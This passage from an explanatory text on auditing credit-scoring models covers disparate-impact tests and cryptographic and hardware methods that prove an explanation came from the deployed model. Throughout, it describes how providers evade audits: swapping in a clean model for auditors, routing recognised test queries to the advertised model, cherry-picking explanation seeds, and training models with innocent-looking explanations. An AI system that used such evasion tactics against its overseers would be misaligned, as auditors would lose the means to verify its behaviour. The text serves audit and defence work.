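3. Look for forbidden features. The auditor lists every feature the trees test. If sex is on the list, the auditor changes it in all 80,000 files and reruns them. If 0.27% of decisions change, the average for sex and status in the German Credit experiment, the auditor can name 216 people whose result depended on their sex. That would justify a finding that the model uses sex, an order to remove it, and new decisions for those it refused.

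4. Compare predictions with repayments. Among approved applicants to whom the model gave an 85% chance of repaying, 90% of 2,000 women and 85% of 2,000 men repaid. The difference is too large to be chance. The model underestimates these women, which would justify correcting its estimates and reconsidering women it narrowly refused. To learn about refused applicants, the supervisor could ask the lender to approve a small random sample of people just below the threshold and follow their repayments.

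5. Inspect the training data. The auditor compares 400 random records with bank statements and finds errors in 12, which puts the true error rate between about 1.6% and 5.2%. This would justify correcting the records and retraining the model. If a group is almost absent, as young people were in Rotterdam, the supervisor could require human decisions for that group until the lender has better data.

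6. Retrain the model. Without postcode and occupation, the approval gap falls from 10 points to 4, and the AUC falls only from 0.800 to 0.797. The lender would then have to justify keeping those features. The auditor also trains 20 models with different random seeds. For 3,200 applicants, at least five of the 20 models disagree with the majority, which would justify a human review for those the lender refused. Finally, the auditor fits a simple scorecard to the same data. If it is about as accurate as the 1,000 trees, the supervisor can ask why the lender needs them.

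7. Check the explanations. The auditor reruns the lender's explanation code and compares the results with the letters applicants received. Unexplained differences would justify a finding that the lender misdescribed its own procedure and an order to send corrected letters. If the letters match, the auditor recalculates the reasons with the supervisor's reference sample and tests the highest-ranked features by changing them. Passing would justify telling applicants that the stated reasons describe the model. It would not excuse the lender from acting on the first six tests.

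## Cryptographic proof that an explanation came from the deployed model

The audit plan for the credit model requires the auditor to match the model file to past decisions. An auditor who never receives the file can't do this, and consistency checks are not a substitute. Suppose the lender scores applicants with a model that subtracts points for women, but answers the auditor with a model that is identical except for that penalty. The explanations the auditor sees would be consistent with the decisions, with one another and across repeated runs, and testing thousands of pairs of applicant files that differ only in sex would reveal no bias.

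This is known as model substitution or model swapping. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting it as a statistical test, in which customers of large language models assume that the provider runs the model it advertises and look for answers that contradict this. The most direct version compares the answers with those of a trusted copy, but nobody outside the lender has a copy of a secret credit model. Even a copy may not be enough, because a provider that recognises some of the test questions can send just those to the advertised model, according to *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026).

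Cryptography offers a different approach. The lender fixes its model in advance without revealing it, then proves that each answer came from that model.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To make the simplest kind of commitment, the lender adds a long random number to the file with its model's weights, runs both through a function that turns any amount of data into a short code, and publishes the code. The commitment is binding, because nobody can feasibly find a second model with the same code, and hiding, because the code reveals nothing about the weights. Without the random number, a competitor who guessed the scorecard's weights could compute the code and confirm the guess.

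A fingerprint alone doesn't show which model produced an answer. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) considers a fraud-detection service that signs every answer and attaches the registered fingerprint, and concludes that a compromised server could still run a different model. The missing piece is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. In outline, it works like this:

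1. The lender writes the computation as equations in whole numbers. For the scorecard, these would multiply each feature by its weight, add up the points and compare the total with 600.
2. It commits to every number in the computation, including the secret weights and all intermediate results.
3. It encodes these numbers as polynomials, in such a way that one wrong step makes an equation between polynomials false.
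4. The equation is tested at a random point that the lender could not predict when it made its commitments. The lender reveals only masked values, which carry no information about the weights.

One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and the point is drawn from a set of roughly 10⁷⁷. A lender that cheated would therefore have at most about a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of passing the check. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the main drawback is that the lender must account for every intermediate value. Proving a computation therefore takes far longer than doing it, while checking the proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

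### How ExpProof works

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applied these tools to explanations. Yadav and Chaudhuri worked on both this paper and *XAudit*, whose main analysis assumed a truthful provider. *ExpProof* replaces part of that assumption with a proof.

Before any customer applies, the lender commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and the settings of the explanation method are either public or also committed. A customer then submits her file with a random number of her own. She gets back a decision, an explanation and a proof, and her computer checks the proof against the published commitments.

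The explanation method is LIME, with 300 altered copies of the customer's file and five features per explanation. The proof covers the model's decision on the original file, the creation of the copies, the model's decision on each copy, the fitting of the linear formula and the choice of the top five features.

A lender that chose its own random seed could run LIME thousands of times and send the explanation it liked best. ExpProof makes the seed by adding a number from the lender to one from the customer. With two-digit numbers, if the lender has committed to 37 and the customer sends 85, the sum is 122, and dropping the hundreds gives a seed of 22. The lender can't change its 37 after seeing her 85, and she doesn't know the 37 when she picks her number. A public function then generates all the copies from the seed. The lender could still pretend that the connection failed and ask her for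 another number, so a customer who has to try again should send the same number.

Fitting the formula inside the proof would be slow, so the lender fits it outside and proves only that the result is close to the best possible. Lower scores are better, and a second calculation gives a floor that no formula's score can fall below. If the lender's formula scores 0.532 and the floor is 0.530, no other formula could be better by more than 0.002. The permitted gap needs to be small. When this year's income and last year's are nearly interchangeable, formulas that use either one get almost the same score, and a large permitted gap would let the lender choose between them.

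Yadav and colleagues tested four versions of standard LIME, which differ in how they draw the copies and whether they give closer copies more weight. They also tested BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains that case instead. This avoids empty explanations for customers so far from the boundary that all 300 copies get the same decision. The data were Adult, German Credit and a set of credit card defaults, with 14 to 23 features. These are the averages for the version they recommend, which draws copies from a bell curve and weights them equally:

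| | Neural network, LIME | Neural network, BorderLIME | Random forest, LIME | Random forest, BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes | 2.02 minutes | 8.46 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 0.44 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB | 16.2 KB | 17.25 KB |

A single customer can therefore check her own explanation in well under a second, whereas a fidelity audit needs thousands of other people's records. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, or fewer than 1,000 weights, and the forests had only five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which the proof requires, also reduced their accuracy by about 1%. The lender would have to use the rounded model on its customers too, or the proof would apply to a slightly different model from the one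 making the decisions.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the refused applicant receives a valid proof, she can be sure that the committed model refuses the file she submitted, and that LIME, run on that model with the agreed settings and a seed nobody chose, produces the explanation she was sent.

She can't be sure that the explanation is any good. LIME's formula may fit the model badly around her case, and other reasonable settings can give a different explanation even if hers was computed correctly. A regulator could address the first problem by requiring the lender to disclose how well the formula fits the 300 copies. This would take little extra work because the proof already involves calculating that figure.

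The proof also doesn't show that the data are true. It would still be valid despite the clerk's typing error in the applicant's debts. But the applicant needs the exact file to check the proof, so she would see the wrong figure. The proof can't establish whether she would have repaid the loan, either.

Yadav and colleagues note that a lender could deliberately train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, and then commit to that model. They suggest combining ExpProof with a proof of how the lender trained the model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, showing that a committed model is exactly what the standard training procedure produces from a committed dataset. For 100 trees and about 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower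 one, with 61 GB of data exchanged. It rules out a model built by hand or trained with a hidden extra objective, though the lender could still have picked misleading data.

### Proving fairness instead

An auditor who suspects discrimination may get more from a proof about the decisions than from a proven explanation. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate with a distance, and proves that changing the sex or race on any file within that distance of the customer's does not change the committed model's decision. This rules out an incoherent pair within that distance, which LIME can't do. In the 2024 tests, a certificate for German Credit took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 KB, but the method handled only very small neural networks.

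Newer systems handle much larger models. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Certified but Private* that earlier fairness proofs handled models with about 100 parameters. Their system took five minutes to prove that small changes to a case can't alter the prediction of a network with 2.9 million parameters, and ten seconds to check the proof. *FairZK* (2025) reports a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculates a limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and some summary facts about the population, so it needs no test dataset. This limit can be higher than the model's true unfairness, so a fair model might fail.

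### Costs in 2026

Proofs of single answers have advanced fastest for language models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and costs about 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and proves about 111 tokens per second for a model with 400.7 billion parameters.

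*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged the cost for the largest models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. The November results suggest that this judgement was too pessimistic.

A lender's model is far smaller, but the proof of an explanation has to cover 301 decisions instead of one. If ExpProof's proving time grew in proportion to the number of trees, proving one explanation from a forest of 1,000 trees would take about six hours. The lender in the audit plan refused 36,000 people last year, so proving an explanation for every refusal would keep about 25 servers busy all year. Faster proof systems would presumably need far fewer servers.

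An auditor could also ask for fewer proofs. After the letters have gone out, the auditor would pick 300 refusals at random and demand a proof for each, using seeds that the lender and the applicants fixed at the time of application. As in the audit plan, if all 300 succeeded, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. Twenty servers could produce the proofs in about four days.

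### Trusted hardware

A less computationally demanding option is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the chip measures the code and data loaded into this area and signs a report of the measurements with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor can compare these measurements with those expected for the approved model and explanation software.

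*Who Audits the Auditor?* puts the typical slowdown for tree-based models at 10–30%. With a slowdown that small, a lender could explain every decision with almost any method, including SHAP with a large reference sample, without redesigning the method for a proof system. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and the lender under audit may have possession of the machine.

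In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out another limitation: the signed reports of existing systems cover only the state in which the environment started, not what happened afterwards. Their system, EVOLVE, monitors each operation as it runs and ties the result to measurements of its inputs and outputs, which is what an auditor of individual decisions needs.

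Trusted hardware can also protect the auditor's tests. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware runs the auditor's code and data on the provider's model, checks the model's fingerprint and releases a single combined result. For a model of 1,000 trees, trusted hardware seems more practical for now, unless the auditor has a particular reason to distrust the chip.

### Tying the commitment to live decisions

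These proofs are useful only if the committed model is the one that decides real cases. The lender must publish a single commitment for everyone, ideally in a public, dated log. Otherwise, it could give each customer a different commitment and use a different model for each, and every proof would still be valid.

ExpProof depends on customers checking their own proofs, which many won't do. *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) shifts most of the work to an auditor. The applicant and the lender exchange signed copies of her file and the decision, and her software sends the auditor a fingerprint of both. Later, the lender proves the gap in approval rates between two groups across all recorded decisions. The auditor then samples ν decisions from each group. The lender must prove that the committed model made each sampled decision and that the record matches the applicant's fingerprint.

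If the lender has shifted the gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

A lender can misstate the gap between two groups' approval rates only by falsifying decisions. To change the gap by ε, it must change at least one group's rate by ε/2, which means falsifying at least that share of the group's records. For a 99% chance of catching a lender that hides one percentage point, the auditor needs 919 decisions from each group, however many applicants there were. In the 2024 tests, exchanging signatures took about a quarter of a second per application, and auditing 7,600 decisions by a simple model took under an hour and a half on a laptop. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that six of nine certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to a provider that prepares its model for test data it already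 knows. OATH avoids this weakness by auditing real customers' cases.

The link still depends on honest behavior that the cryptography doesn't enforce. Franzese and colleagues assume that the lender doesn't collude with applicants or the auditor, that nobody invents fake applicants, and that applicants submit true information. A lender that could add a few thousand fictitious women with excellent finances would close its measured approval gap without changing any real decision. The audit also misses applicants whose software never sends a fingerprint.

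When staff overrule the model, their decisions would fail the check even if they were honest, so the lender would need to record them separately. It could then put unfair refusals in that category. An auditor should at least compare how often staff overrule the model for men and for women.
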